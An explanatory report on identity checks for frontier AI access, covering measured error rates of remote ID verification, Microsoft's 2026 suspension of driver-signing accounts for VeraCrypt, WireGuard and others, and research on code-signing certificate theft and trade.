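# Identity checks for access to frontier AI models, and what they cost the people they wrongly shut out

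## What an identity check does and the two errors it makes

An identity gate is a rule that a person or organisation must prove who they are before using a service or a stronger version of it. Banks and the companies that vouch for software publishers have used such gates for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, began using them in 2025 and 2026. Many of these models' capabilities are dual-use. The same skill that helps a hospital's engineers find and repair a flaw in their software would help a thief find and exploit it. Developers use gates to serve the engineers and refuse the thief, but they have to tell them apart mostly by their documents.

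Anthropic may ask users of Claude, its AI assistant, to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities" or during what it calls routine integrity checks. *Identity verification on Claude*, an Anthropic help page, says the user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots, licences stored on a phone, student cards or temporary paper IDs. Persona, an outside company that OpenAI also uses, collects the images. A user who fails can retake the photo or try another document, and can write to Anthropic after running out of attempts.

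### Identity, login, trust and monitoring

An identity check performs identity proofing, which NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard, define as linking the user of an online service to a real person, with varying degrees of confidence. Logging in, or authentication, shows only that the person using the account today is the one who opened it. A password can do that without anyone knowing the account holder's name.

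Deciding whether to trust someone with a capability is separate from checking their identity, and NIST excludes decisions about suitability from its guidelines. A genuine passport in its owner's hands establishes a name and date of birth, but not whether the owner repairs power-station software or breaks into it. Monitoring concerns what people do once they have access, and a company can monitor an anonymous account as easily as a named one. Proof of identity adds accountability, because the company can then ban the person instead of an email address.

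A company that does only identity proofing will admit any attacker willing to show a real passport and turn away a harmless person whose passport expired last month.

### From banks to AI models

Banks confirm each customer's identity and screen the customer against risk lists, a practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the American version. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, and the bank checks the name against lists of known or suspected terrorists. The bank examines riskier customers more closely, and may require the names of a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), search the press for them and review past transactions.

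The 2023 version of KYC for AI applied to a different customer, someone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify these customers, report high-risk ones and refuse those the government named. One motive was to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them over the internet. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, adopted part of the proposal as an identification programme for foreign cloud customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the programme to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

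Few people would have faced these checks. Egan and Heim's scheme excluded the everyday use of finished models, and Heim and colleagues had in mind customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A firm that spends that much has lawyers who can step in when a check goes wrong.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* moved the check to the model's users. A developer would first decide which uses justify access to a dangerous capability. It would then ask applicants for a statement of intended use and a government ID, search terrorist lists and news reports for their names, and review their past queries for warning signs. In one arrangement, people who pass would get a model with the capability and everyone else would get a model without it. The developer would keep watching for sudden jumps in usage, accounts that change hands and connections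 from sanctioned countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar proposal for scientists, so that a virologist who studies pathogens could use capabilities that the general public cannot.

### How a remote check works

A document-and-selfie check has three steps, which NIST calls resolution, validation and verification, and an honest applicant has to pass all of them. Resolution means collecting enough detail to single out one person. The applicant photographs an identity card, and software reads the name, date of birth and document number. Glare or a shaky hand can make the attempt fail at this step.

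Validation checks whether the card is genuine and its details are correct. Software compares the layout with the known format for that kind of card, looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable strip. Under the NIST standard, the checker must also compare the details with a reliable outside record, such as a licensing department's files. Someone who has just moved or changed their name can fail this comparison even with a valid card.

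Verification checks whether the card belongs to the person holding the phone. Software scores how closely the selfie resembles the card's photograph, and the score must reach a threshold. A liveness check, or presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a printed picture or a mask. Some versions require the applicant to blink or turn their head, while others only analyse the image. Attackers can also bypass the camera and inject a forged video into the data sent to the checker, so NIST requires checkers to look for virtual cameras and traces of manipulation. The applicant then passes, fails or goes to a human reviewer.

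For a business, Anthropic asks for the legal name, address and registration number, along with the ID of the person applying on its behalf. A checker can look the number up in a company register and compare the entries. Confirming that the applicant acts for the company, or that nobody on a sanctions list owns or controls it, is harder, which is why banks ask about beneficial owners. A mistyped number is enough to fail the check. An informal group, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software together, may not have a registration number.

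### False lockout and false acceptance

A false lockout occurs when a gate refuses, suspends or bans a legitimate user by mistake. A false acceptance occurs when someone the gate is meant to stop gets through. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate applicants a check refuses.

Where a check produces a score, moving the threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) gives an example from login, using a system that continuously monitors the user's face. At the stricter setting, it locked out the rightful user in 27 of 121 recordings. The looser setting reduced that to 10, but the system then took 20 seconds instead of 9 to lock out a stranger who had picked up the phone.

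Laboratories measure false acceptance by testing checks with fakes. But an attacker can pay a stranger to take the check with the stranger's own passport and face. Because these are real, even a check with a perfect laboratory score would let the attacker in. Measured false acceptance rates are therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of how often checks let the wrong people in.

### Measured error rates

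The US General Services Administration (GSA) ran one of the more realistic tests of how often honest people fail. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,991 people who photographed their ID and took a selfie for five commercial products in random order, on their own phones and in their own surroundings. Reviewers checked the submissions by hand to remove fraudulent ones. A rejection at any step counted as an error. The researchers replaced the products' names with animal names and calculated how far a demographic group's error rate for each product could differ from the average by chance.

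| Product | Genuine people refused | Range expected by chance | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | none reported |

Dingo therefore refused more than a fifth of the Black participants. "None" in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people and small groups produce wide ranges. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog came close to the upper limit for that group.

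These rates could be too low or too high for a real identity check. Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway, who may well have had the most trouble. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so those who failed didn't know to take a better photo. Anthropic allows several attempts and reports that better lighting or a different document resolves most failures. The share of people who end up locked out should therefore be well below the share who fail once, though Anthropic's help page gives no figure for either. Persona's own rate is also unknown. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six vendors from a GSA privacy assessment of the study, and Persona is not among them.

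The GSA study did not cover fakes, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested for both errors in 2025. It gave seven document-checking products real IDs from Maryland and California and forgeries from an investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one product refused only 0.6% of the real documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another refused over 97% of the real documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it accepted forgeries at a higher rate than genuine documents. The best product refused 3.15% of genuine documents and accepted 0.88% of fakes, according to its vendor, Microblink. Matching selfies to ID photographs went better, with 10 of 16 products meeting the department's minimum standard.

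How often liveness checks reject real people depends heavily on the setting. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial products on 634 volunteers. The vendors had tuned their products to reject 1% of real faces. On average, the products rejected 4% in office light with staff helping, 8% when volunteers used an automatic selfie app alone, and 14% in dim light. A few bad products account for many of these rejections. One rejected 66% of iPhone selfies taken in the dim room, while another never rejected more than 2% on any phone in any setting. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* also gives a low rejection rate, 0.7%, for the department's liveness matching, although 148 volunteers are too few to distinguish 0.7% from 2%.

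Errors also add up across the steps of a check. NIST lets a checker refuse up to 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine face matches, and accept up to 10% of fake documents and one wrong face in 10,000. If the two kinds of refusal are independent, a product at both refusal limits turns away about 11% of honest applicants on the first attempt, before counting any liveness failures. Marmot turned away roughly the same share. NIST's standard also requires a complaints route that is easy to find, and recommends a trained human referee for people the software can't verify. AI companies don't have to follow the standard.

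### Why most of the people refused are honest

The share of refused applicants who are honest depends on how rare attackers are, as well as on the check's error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are attackers, and the check refuses 3% of honest applicants and 60% of attackers. It then refuses 2,997 of the 99,900 honest applicants and 60 attackers, so about 98% of the people it refuses are honest.

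If attackers make up a share *b* of applicants, the false rejection rate is *r* and the check stops a share *s* of attackers, then honest people's share of refusals is (1 − *b*)*r* / ((1 − *b*)*r* + *bs*). Catching more attackers barely changes this share, which would still be 97% if the check stopped all 100 attackers. Lowering the false rejection rate to New Zealand's 0.7% reduces it somewhat more, to 92%. At the original error rates, attackers would have to be nearly 5% of applicants for refusals to split evenly between attackers and honest people.

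A failed check is therefore very weak evidence against the person who failed it, and a support team that treats it as a sign of guilt will nearly always be wrong. The check does reduce the share of attackers, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 2,400 people admitted. Whether that justifies 2,997 wrongful lockouts depends on how much each one harms the person shut out and on what the 60 blocked attackers would have done with access.

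If people could try three times, and each attempt had the same odds regardless of earlier results, the check would shut out only about three honest people, but also only 22 of the 100 attackers. In practice, a cracked passport or cheap camera that fails once tends to fail again, so the honest people still shut out after the third attempt will mostly be those whose documents, phones or faces the software handles badly.

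## Windows driver signing: the 2026 suspension of VeraCrypt, WireGuard and others

In early 2026 Microsoft locked the developers of several widely used security programs out of the accounts they needed to update their software on Windows. It was enforcing an identity check it had announced the previous October. Several of the developers said they hadn't known about the check, and others lost access after passing it. Tests such as the GSA's would not count either group, because they measure how many people take a check and fail it.

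### Why a driver needs Microsoft's signature

A driver is software that connects the operating system to a device, or to something that behaves like one. WireGuard, free VPN software for encrypted network connections, uses a driver to add a virtual network card to the computer. VeraCrypt encrypts whole disks, and its driver encrypts and decrypts data as Windows writes and reads it. These drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where almost nothing restricts them. A faulty driver can crash the machine, and a malicious one can switch off antivirus software.

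Current versions of Windows therefore load only signed kernel drivers. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a computer can tell who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. To sign an ordinary application, a developer buys a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the buyer's identity. A driver also needs Microsoft's signature. The developer signs the driver package with an "extended validation" certificate, which is expensive and requires a stricter identity check, and uploads it to Microsoft's Hardware Dev Center. Microsoft signs the package and returns it.

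Uploading a driver requires an account in the Windows Hardware Program, according to It's FOSS's *Microsoft Locked Out VeraCrypt, WireGuard, and Windscribe from Pushing Windows Updates*. Despite the program's name, many members make no hardware. Jason Donenfeld, who created WireGuard, explained on Hacker News, where he writes as zx2c4, that an ordinary certificate authority signs the WireGuard application and only the driver depends on Microsoft.

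If a certificate authority turned Donenfeld away, he could try another. But only Microsoft can sign his driver, so he has nowhere else to go if it refuses him. Opening a new account may not work either. When one developer tried that in 2025, Microsoft's portal rejected the signing certificate because the old, deactivated account had already used it.

Drivers that Microsoft has already signed still work after a suspension, so users can keep running the version they have. The developer can still repair the application around the driver but cannot change the driver itself.

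### The rule of 16 October 2025

*Action Required* (NatachaC, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog for driver developers, announced on 1 October that mandatory verification would begin on 16 October for every Hardware Program member who had not completed it since April 2024. Members had 30 days from Microsoft's request to prove their identity with a passport, driving licence or other national ID.

Microsoft required the name on the ID to match the account's "primary contact", the person the company had listed as responsible for it. That person's email address had to be a monitored, individual work address. Microsoft would mark anyone who missed the deadline or failed a requirement as "Rejected" and suspend them from the programme. The announcement mentioned no intermediate stage, such as one in which an account's owner could still publish security fixes while sorting out the paperwork.

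Microsoft had reason to check who was submitting drivers, because attackers had previously got it to sign malicious ones. A signed malicious driver gives an attacker access to the most protected part of Windows. Windows Central's *The fastest path towards reinstatement* describes the verification as an extra layer of security for that reason.

But the requirements suited a large company with an up-to-date staff list better than a small team that had set up its account years earlier. One developer failed because the account said "Tom" and the legal name was "Thomas", and the verification link then expired. Thomas Eckert, whose company AudioScience needs signed drivers for its devices, lost access too and started a discussion on a forum for Windows driver developers, *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*. According to one reply, another team had to replace its shared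 email address with one in the form of a person's name before it could pass.

Au10tix, an outside company, checked the IDs, much as Persona does for Anthropic. A member who passed then went through "employment verification", which was meant to link the person to the company.

### Lockouts from January to March 2026

Mounir Idrassi, VeraCrypt's developer, lost his account in mid-January. CyberInsider reports that he received only an automated message that his organisation had failed verification checks, with no option to appeal. This doesn't necessarily mean he took a check and failed it, because under its rule Microsoft also gave the status "Rejected" to people who never responded.

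Idrassi tried to contact Microsoft in several ways but reached only bots and automatic replies. At the end of March he posted about the problem on VeraCrypt's forum. Linuxiac's *VeraCrypt Developer Says Microsoft Terminated Windows Signing Account* quotes him as saying he had used the account "for years" to sign VeraCrypt's drivers and its bootloader, the small program that runs before Windows starts.

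Less prominent developers were having the same trouble. A developer writing as dftb commented under NatachaC's post that they had needed to sign a driver on 19 January and found their account locked. They had last signed drivers in early 2025 and didn't recall any notification. Microsoft's portal listed the identity check as waiting for the developer's action but had no button to start it. Dftb received a link after several support requests, and the whole process took five days. Another commenter with the same missing button had a working account about a day after support staff reset the check.

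Donenfeld learned of the rule in late March, when he tried to submit a new WireGuard driver as part of the first major update to the Windows version in four years. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* gives his account of what happened next. He completed the identity check at once, but still had to appeal to get the suspension lifted. To appeal, he had to open a support ticket, which a suspended account could not do. He went through Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, instead and was redirected to the right department. Microsoft then told him that the appeal could take up to 60 days.

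Windscribe, a VPN company, was also locked out and had spent more than a month trying to resolve it. Windows Central's *Not every 'WTF micro$oft' moment is a slam dunk* quotes its complaint that "Support is non-existent" and its request to hear from anyone who knew a human at Microsoft. Microsoft also suspended the account of the developers of MemTest86, a program that tests computer memory for faults.

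### The reinstatements of April 2026

In early April the news site 404 Media reported Idrassi's case in *Microsoft Abruptly Terminates VeraCrypt Account, Halting Windows Updates*. Donenfeld wrote in a Hacker News discussion of VeraCrypt's suspension that the same thing had happened to WireGuard, and he repeated this on X later that day. He ended the Hacker News comment by giving his email address and asking anyone at Microsoft who could help to write to him.

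Microsoft executives responded quickly. On 8 April Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote on X that he had emailed VeraCrypt and would get the account unblocked. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, helped bring the matter to Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows and devices division. Davuluri said that Microsoft had contacted Idrassi and Donenfeld, and that they should be able to work again soon. Idrassi confirmed this on the VeraCrypt forum early on 9 April.

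WireGuard got its account back about a day after Donenfeld's comments drew attention. On 10 April Donenfeld (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] WireGuardNT v0.11 and WireGuard for Windows v0.6 Released*, published the delayed update and attributed the suspension to "bureaucratic processes getting a bit out of hand" rather than malice or conspiracy. He also pointed out that many news articles still described the account as blocked. Eight days later Donenfeld (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] WireGuard for Windows and WireGuardNT, Version 1.0*, announced the release of version 1.0.

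VeraCrypt evidently regained access too, because it later published Windows releases with repaired drivers. For Windscribe, Tom's Guide's *Windscribe and WireGuard have Microsoft developer accounts frozen in surprise verification mix-up* reports Hanselman's public assurance that Microsoft would fix the accounts.

### Did Microsoft warn them?

Davuluri said that Microsoft had "worked hard to make sure partners understood this was coming", with emails, banners and reminders. Hanselman conceded that Microsoft does some dumb things, "but sometimes it's just check emails and verify your accounts". Idrassi and Donenfeld said they had received no notice, as did several people in Eckert's discussion.

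Both sides may be telling the truth, because people can miss notices that a company did send. heise online suggests that people who write only software may not think of themselves as members of a hardware programme, and may have assumed the emails were meant for someone else. Only people who log in to the portal see its banner, and Donenfeld may have had little reason to log in, since WireGuard was preparing its first major Windows update in four years.

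Emails could also get lost inside a company. In *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*, a developer recounts waiting two or three weeks for an answer to a support request before discovering that Microsoft had replied the next day. The mail system at the developer's company had marked the reply as spam because of an odd header. The developer had also seen a verification request in the account settings, but a colleague, the account's administrator, had to complete it, so a notice sent only to the developer would not have helped.

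Some cases are harder to explain by unread email. One participant in Eckert's discussion had last verified about a year before the lockout. The rule covered only members who had not verified since April 2024, so this developer should have been exempt if the earlier check was of the same kind. Another took the Au10tix check after a first lockout and could sign drivers again, but lost access again two or three weeks later. Windscribe said its account had long been verified.

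Donenfeld's case is less clear. Tom's Guide reports that he told PCMag his account had already passed verification, and presents this as a sign that the policy didn't explain everything. But he passed the check after discovering the suspension, so his statement doesn't necessarily mean he had verified before it. Maruccia reports in *VeraCrypt, WireGuard among projects disrupted by Microsoft account suspensions* that Donenfeld also doubted whether verification was the main issue. Donenfeld later attributed the suspension simply to bureaucracy.

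Hanselman's explanation probably fits many of the suspensions, but not all. Microsoft appears to have suspended some developers who had met the requirement, along with those who missed the deadline. Even for those who missed it, suspension was poor evidence of risk, because an honest developer who overlooked an email and an attacker unwilling to show a passport would both fail to respond within 30 days and receive the same "Rejected" status.

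### Why passing the check did not restore access

Developers who failed Microsoft's verification could lose their membership of the Hardware Program, and passing later did not automatically restore it. In *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*, developers describe how their status showed no problem while the hardware section of the portal had vanished. When one of them tried to rejoin the programme, the portal displayed a message, with no reason, that the developer had already enrolled but "your program registration is deactivated".

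Microsoft also verified companies separately from their staff. One developer found that Microsoft had verified their company but rejected them as an individual. The developer had reasonably assumed that everything was in order, because Microsoft had signed a driver for them on 21 October 2025, five days after the rule took effect.

Eckert quotes the help text's advice to anyone with a "Rejected" status and no "Fix now" button: "there's no further action required. The account is suspended." He opened a support request anyway, and Microsoft closed it without a solution.

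Other suspended developers could not get that far, because the support form had a compulsory field they were unable to fill in and the general support page sent them back to the portal's own support. One developer found that changing the email address in the account's legal details, even if they corrected it straight afterwards, seemed to trigger a new identity check. Another reached a person by describing the lockout as a login problem. Developers shared these workarounds, which worked for only some people, and learning about them depended on knowing others who were locked out.

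### The temporary process and the role of publicity

On 13 April Microsoft updated NatachaC's post to acknowledge that some suspended partners were struggling to regain access. It also introduced a temporary process to speed up reinstatement. A developer would open a support case and explain their business reason for needing the Hardware Dev Center. Microsoft would restore access only after the account met all outstanding requirements, including identity verification. Driver developers also circulated a Microsoft form that was supposed to get stuck cases to the right people.

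This was an improvement, since suspended developers now had a recognised way to ask for help. It solved the problem for at least one person in Eckert's discussion, but others were sent back to steps they had already completed. A week after verifying one developer's account, Microsoft told the developer that it was not verified. Another developer sent a screenshot of a completed verification and received a request for evidence that the account was compliant. A developer who eventually succeeded advised including the seller ID in the screenshot, because support staff otherwise closed the ticket when they could not match it to a customer.

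Several developers regained their accounts soon after complaining publicly. The table compares what they got from support with what happened after a public appeal.

| Developer | Through support | After a public appeal |
|---|---|---|
| VeraCrypt | No access for about 12 weeks | Promise of access within days of press coverage |
| WireGuard | Two weeks' wait, with up to 60 days quoted | Access after about a day |
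| Windscribe | No progress in over a month | Public assurance from Hanselman |
| A company in Eckert's discussion | Several closed tickets | Access a few hours after a message to a Microsoft employee on X |
| Another developer there | Requests for evidence already supplied | Access half an hour after a message on X |
| dftb | Access after five days | Only a comment under Microsoft's announcement |

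The last two successes on X came after the temporary process had begun, so a support ticket may have succeeded anyway. The developer who waited half an hour wondered whether it was a coincidence. People whose public messages went unanswered are also less likely to have reported them. WireGuard is better evidence that publicity helped, because Donenfeld had already proved his identity and was waiting in the official queue, and his account came back within about a day of the publicity. He credited the online discussion with catching Microsoft's attention.

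After WireGuard's return, a Hacker News user congratulated Donenfeld and asked what happened to developers who couldn't attract that kind of attention. Another said their company had been locked out of the signing page for over a month, even though its account counted as correctly enrolled. WireGuard has millions of potential advocates, while a maker of specialised audio equipment might have a few hundred customers. One developer in Eckert's discussion was already dreading having to ask customers to contact Microsoft on the firm's behalf.

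Davuluri promised to review how Microsoft communicates changes like this. But under the temporary process, members still had to prove their identity, and doing so still did not by itself end a suspension.

### Urgent fixes

The greatest danger was that somebody might discover a serious flaw in a driver while its developer was locked out. Donenfeld gave the example of a flaw that let attackers run their own code on users' computers. If criminals were already exploiting it, he would have to fix the driver immediately, but Microsoft would tell him to wait up to 60 days. He stressed that this flaw was hypothetical. The suspension actually delayed a WireGuard release and took up a couple of weeks of Donenfeld's time.

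VeraCrypt was exposed for much longer. Releasebot's *VeraCrypt Release Notes* (2026) lists a version dated 24 October that fixed stability problems users had reported in the previous version's Windows driver. If those problems had come to light in February, Idrassi could have written the same fix but could not have given Windows users a driver that their computers would load.

The suspensions hurt hardware companies commercially. Windows customers may be unable to use a new device until its maker can supply a driver, and an existing device may stop working properly if Windows changes and the maker cannot update the driver. The identity check was meant to protect these customers from malicious drivers, but it could also prevent them from getting fixes for faulty ones.

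### VeraCrypt and the June certificate deadline

VeraCrypt also had a problem tied to a specific date. When someone encrypts the disk that holds Windows, the computer can't read Windows until it has the password. VeraCrypt therefore installs its own bootloader, which asks for the password, unlocks the disk and starts Windows.

Most modern computers have Secure Boot, which applies code signing to this stage. The computer's built-in software, or firmware, holds a list of trusted certificates and runs a bootloader only if its signature leads back to one of them. Microsoft signs bootloaders for outside developers, and Idrassi got those signatures through the account he had lost.

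VeraCrypt's existing bootloader depended on a 2011 Microsoft certificate that was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes the certificates issued in 2023 to replace it. Idrassi needed a signature under the newer certificate but had no way to request one. He warned that people who had encrypted their Windows disks might be unable to start their computers.

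The expiry date was less critical than that warning could suggest. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a device without the new certificates will still start and run normally after the old ones expire, but it will miss later security improvements to the start-up process. Microsoft was writing about Windows devices in general, not VeraCrypt in particular, but firmware does not automatically reject everything previously signed with a certificate once that certificate expires.

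Trellix, a security company, identifies two changes that could stop an encrypted computer from starting. The computer's list of trusted software could change to reject the 2011 certificate, which is called revocation, or new hardware could come without that certificate. On such a machine, VeraCrypt's old bootloader would fail before it could ask for the password. The owner could turn off Secure Boot to start the computer, but would lose the protection it provides against tampering.

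A lockout that lasted past June would therefore have caused trouble gradually, probably starting with people who bought new computers. About eleven weeks before the deadline, Microsoft promised to restore Idrassi's access, which removed the immediate obstacle, but he still had to move VeraCrypt's users to the new certificates. The October release added a safeguard against installing an incompatible bootloader while Secure Boot is on, and a warning for people whose start-up files still needed the change. A release dated 2 November warned users if a new rescue disk, needed when a computer fails to start, was about to reuse a Windows start-up file signed under a 2011 certificate.

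## Code-signing certificates: identity checks and the trade in certificates

Certificate authorities were checking software publishers' identities long before Microsoft asked driver developers for their passports, and attackers have been deceiving them since at least 2001. That year, according to *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017), VeriSign, one of the largest authorities, issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who had claimed to work there. Researchers have since extracted thousands of certificates from malware and watched criminals sell new ones. Because these studies start from malware, they provide good evidence of how attackers get past identity checks but almost none about honest publishers who fail them.

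### How a publisher gets a certificate

To sign software, a publisher generates two linked keys. The private key creates signatures and must stay secret, while anyone can use the public key to check them. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named publisher. Windows displays that name when a signed program requires administrator rights.

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software companies that rely on their certificates, sets the minimum checks for code-signing certificates. Before issuing an ordinary certificate to an organisation, an authority must confirm the organisation's legal identity and address, for example in a government register or a commercial database. It must also confirm that the person applying has permission to apply, using contact details that it verified independently of that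 person. If the organisation is less than three years old, the authority must check that person's identity too. Individuals can get an ordinary certificate, but it carries their legal name, which is a problem for developers who work under a pseudonym.

Extended validation, which Microsoft requires for drivers, goes further. The authority must establish that the organisation does business at a real address and not a mail drop, and must verify who may sign the contract and approve the request. For an unincorporated business, one of the people behind it must also appear in person before a notary, lawyer, accountant or employee of the authority, with photo identification and at least two other documents, including one from a financial institution. Extended validation is available to companies, other businesses, government bodies and international organisations, but not to private individuals,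 so a lone developer needs a business to publish a Windows driver.

### What revocation does

An authority that discovers a stolen key or a false publisher can revoke the certificate, either by adding it to a published list or by reporting the revocation when a computer checks the certificate online. But publishers usually have an independent service timestamp their signatures so that their software stays valid after the certificate expires. Windows accepts timestamped software that was signed before the revocation date. If the authority sets that date too late, some malware signed with the certificate stays valid, while too early a date also invalidates the publisher's legitimate software.

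Authorities do not revoke most abused certificates. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.33 million pieces of malware with signatures of some kind and found that 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities had been used to sign them. The authorities had revoked only 2,072 of these certificates, or 17.6%. Of 1,354 revoked certificates whose malware carried timestamps, 322 had revocation dates too late to cover all the malware they had signed.

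Many of the remaining certificates may now be impossible to revoke. Windows expects an authority to sign its revocation notices with the same certificate it used to issue the publisher's certificate, and that issuing certificate may have expired. Zhao and colleagues call certificates in this position "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates met the conditions. One large authority confirmed that this problem prevented it from revoking a certificate they had reported.

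### Stuxnet and the theft of real firms' keys

An attacker who steals an honest publisher's key doesn't have to pass an identity check. Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, installed drivers signed with keys from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. VeriSign had issued one of the certificates to Realtek, a real company entitled to it. When VeriSign revoked the certificate, it set the revocation date to the day the attackers had signed their malware. This also invalidated the signatures on all the legitimate files Realtek had signed with it after that day.

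Kim and colleagues studied how common such thefts were outside government-built malware. They began with antivirus reports on more than a million suspicious signed files. Filtering out adware and doubtful cases left 325 files that were obvious malware, and 189 of these carried correct signatures from 111 certificates. They classed a certificate as compromised if it had signed both legitimate software and malware. For the others, they searched company records and the internet to see whether the publisher was real.

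Using this method, the researchers found that attackers had stolen the keys to 72 of the certificates. In three more cases, attackers had infected developers' computers so that the developers signed the malicious code themselves. Authorities had issued another 27 certificates to impostors. In 22 of those cases the attacker had used the identity of a real company, typically one that didn't make software and so wouldn't already have a certificate, and in five the attacker had used a shell company. Theft was more than twice as common as deceiving an authority. The researchers could not classify the remaining nine certificates.

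In 101 of the 325 cases, the attackers needed neither because they had copied a signature from another file. Such a signature fails Windows' check because it doesn't match the program, but it can still help malware evade antivirus software. When Kim and colleagues attached copied signatures to known ransomware, 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least one sample that they had caught without the signature.

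### "Issued for Abuse": buying a new identity

In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied the supply of certificates and the malware that used them. They searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading sellers. One opened an online shop, Codesigning Guru, in August 2017, and the researchers recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 ordinary certificates for a total of $16,150, often within a day of listing them. To study demand, the researchers collected 14,221 pieces of correctly signed malware and extracted 1,163 certificates.

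All four sellers said they got their certificates straight from an authority and sold each one to only one customer. One seller kept several publisher identities ready so customers could choose a name. None seemed worried about revocation, which they said took "ages", and some offered a free or cheap replacement if a certificate stopped working too soon.

Kozák and colleagues could not reuse the earlier test for theft, because signing both harmless programs and malware was no longer good evidence that a certificate had been stolen. Microsoft had added SmartScreen, which warns people about downloaded programs from unfamiliar publishers, to Windows 10. Criminals responded by signing harmless programs first, to build up a reputation, and malware afterwards. Some of the 72 "compromised" certificates in the earlier study may have been used this way rather than stolen.

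The researchers instead looked at how soon after being issued each certificate was used to sign malware. A thief might steal a key at any point in a certificate's one-to-three-year life, whereas a criminal who has just bought a certificate will probably use it soon. Of the 603 certificates with a reliable signing date, about 45% had been used to sign malware within a month of being issued and 55% within two months. The researchers concluded that buying newly issued certificates had become more common than theft. The timing supports the existence of a large trade in new certificates, but it can't show how any particular certificate was obtained, and the 45% used after two months could include many stolen ones.

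They also tried to trace certificates from the shop to malware. The shop's owner claimed to sell only certificates issued to British publishers, and the stock page showed which authority had issued each one. During the 104 days, the authority Thawte issued five of the certificates in the malware collection to British publishers. All five were dated on days when the shop added Thawte certificates to its stock, which it did on only nine of the 104 days. If the dates were unrelated, the chance of all five matching would be about (9/104)⁵, or 1 in 200,000. The five publishers were young companies in the British register, and some were only about a month old when they got their certificates. There was no sign that they mainly made software. The seller had either set them up or impersonated them.

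Zhao and colleagues' larger collection shows that theft didn't disappear. Among the certificates used for malware, they identified 238 with stolen keys and 298 that authorities had issued to stolen or invented identities. But they relied mostly on the reasons authorities gave for revoking certificates, which left 11,261 of them (95%) unclassified. On average, each stolen key had signed about 29 pieces of malware, compared with 13 for each certificate obtained under a false identity. Stolen keys also took longer to detect, perhaps because their owners were still using them to sign legitimate software.

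The same study describes how attackers can use one false identity to get many certificates. They changed a company's "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, replaced a capital I with a lowercase L, or inserted an invisible character, so certificate authorities failed to recognise the name. After the authority Sectigo revoked one attacker's first two certificates, it issued the same attacker 16 more, although industry rules forbid issuing certificates to known signers of malware. Sectigo revoked only about half of those. Microsoft, by contrast, had turned an honest developer away from its driver programme because "Tom" did not match "Thomas".

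### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

Driver developers have to satisfy both Microsoft and a certificate authority, and attackers have done so. Trend Micro's *Hunting for a New Stealthy Universal Rootkit Loader* traces the known cases back to June 2021, when researchers reported Netfilter, a driver that helped gamers in China fake their location. Four months later, the security company Bitdefender described FiveSys, which stole gamers' passwords and hijacked their in-game purchases.

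A more serious case followed in 2022, when attackers got Microsoft to sign Poortry, a driver that shuts down security software so that an intruder can work undisturbed. SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses* (2022) describes its use against telecommunications, financial and outsourcing companies. The intruders already had administrator rights on the computers, according to Microsoft's security advisory *ADV220005* (2022). They needed the signature to load their own code into the kernel.

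Microsoft found no break-in to its own systems. Several developer accounts had submitted the drivers through the normal process, and Microsoft suspended those accounts. SC Magazine's *Microsoft blocks threat actors that obtained signed drivers to deploy ransomware* dates the security companies' reports to 19 October 2022 and the revocation of the affected files' certificates to 13 December, eight weeks later.

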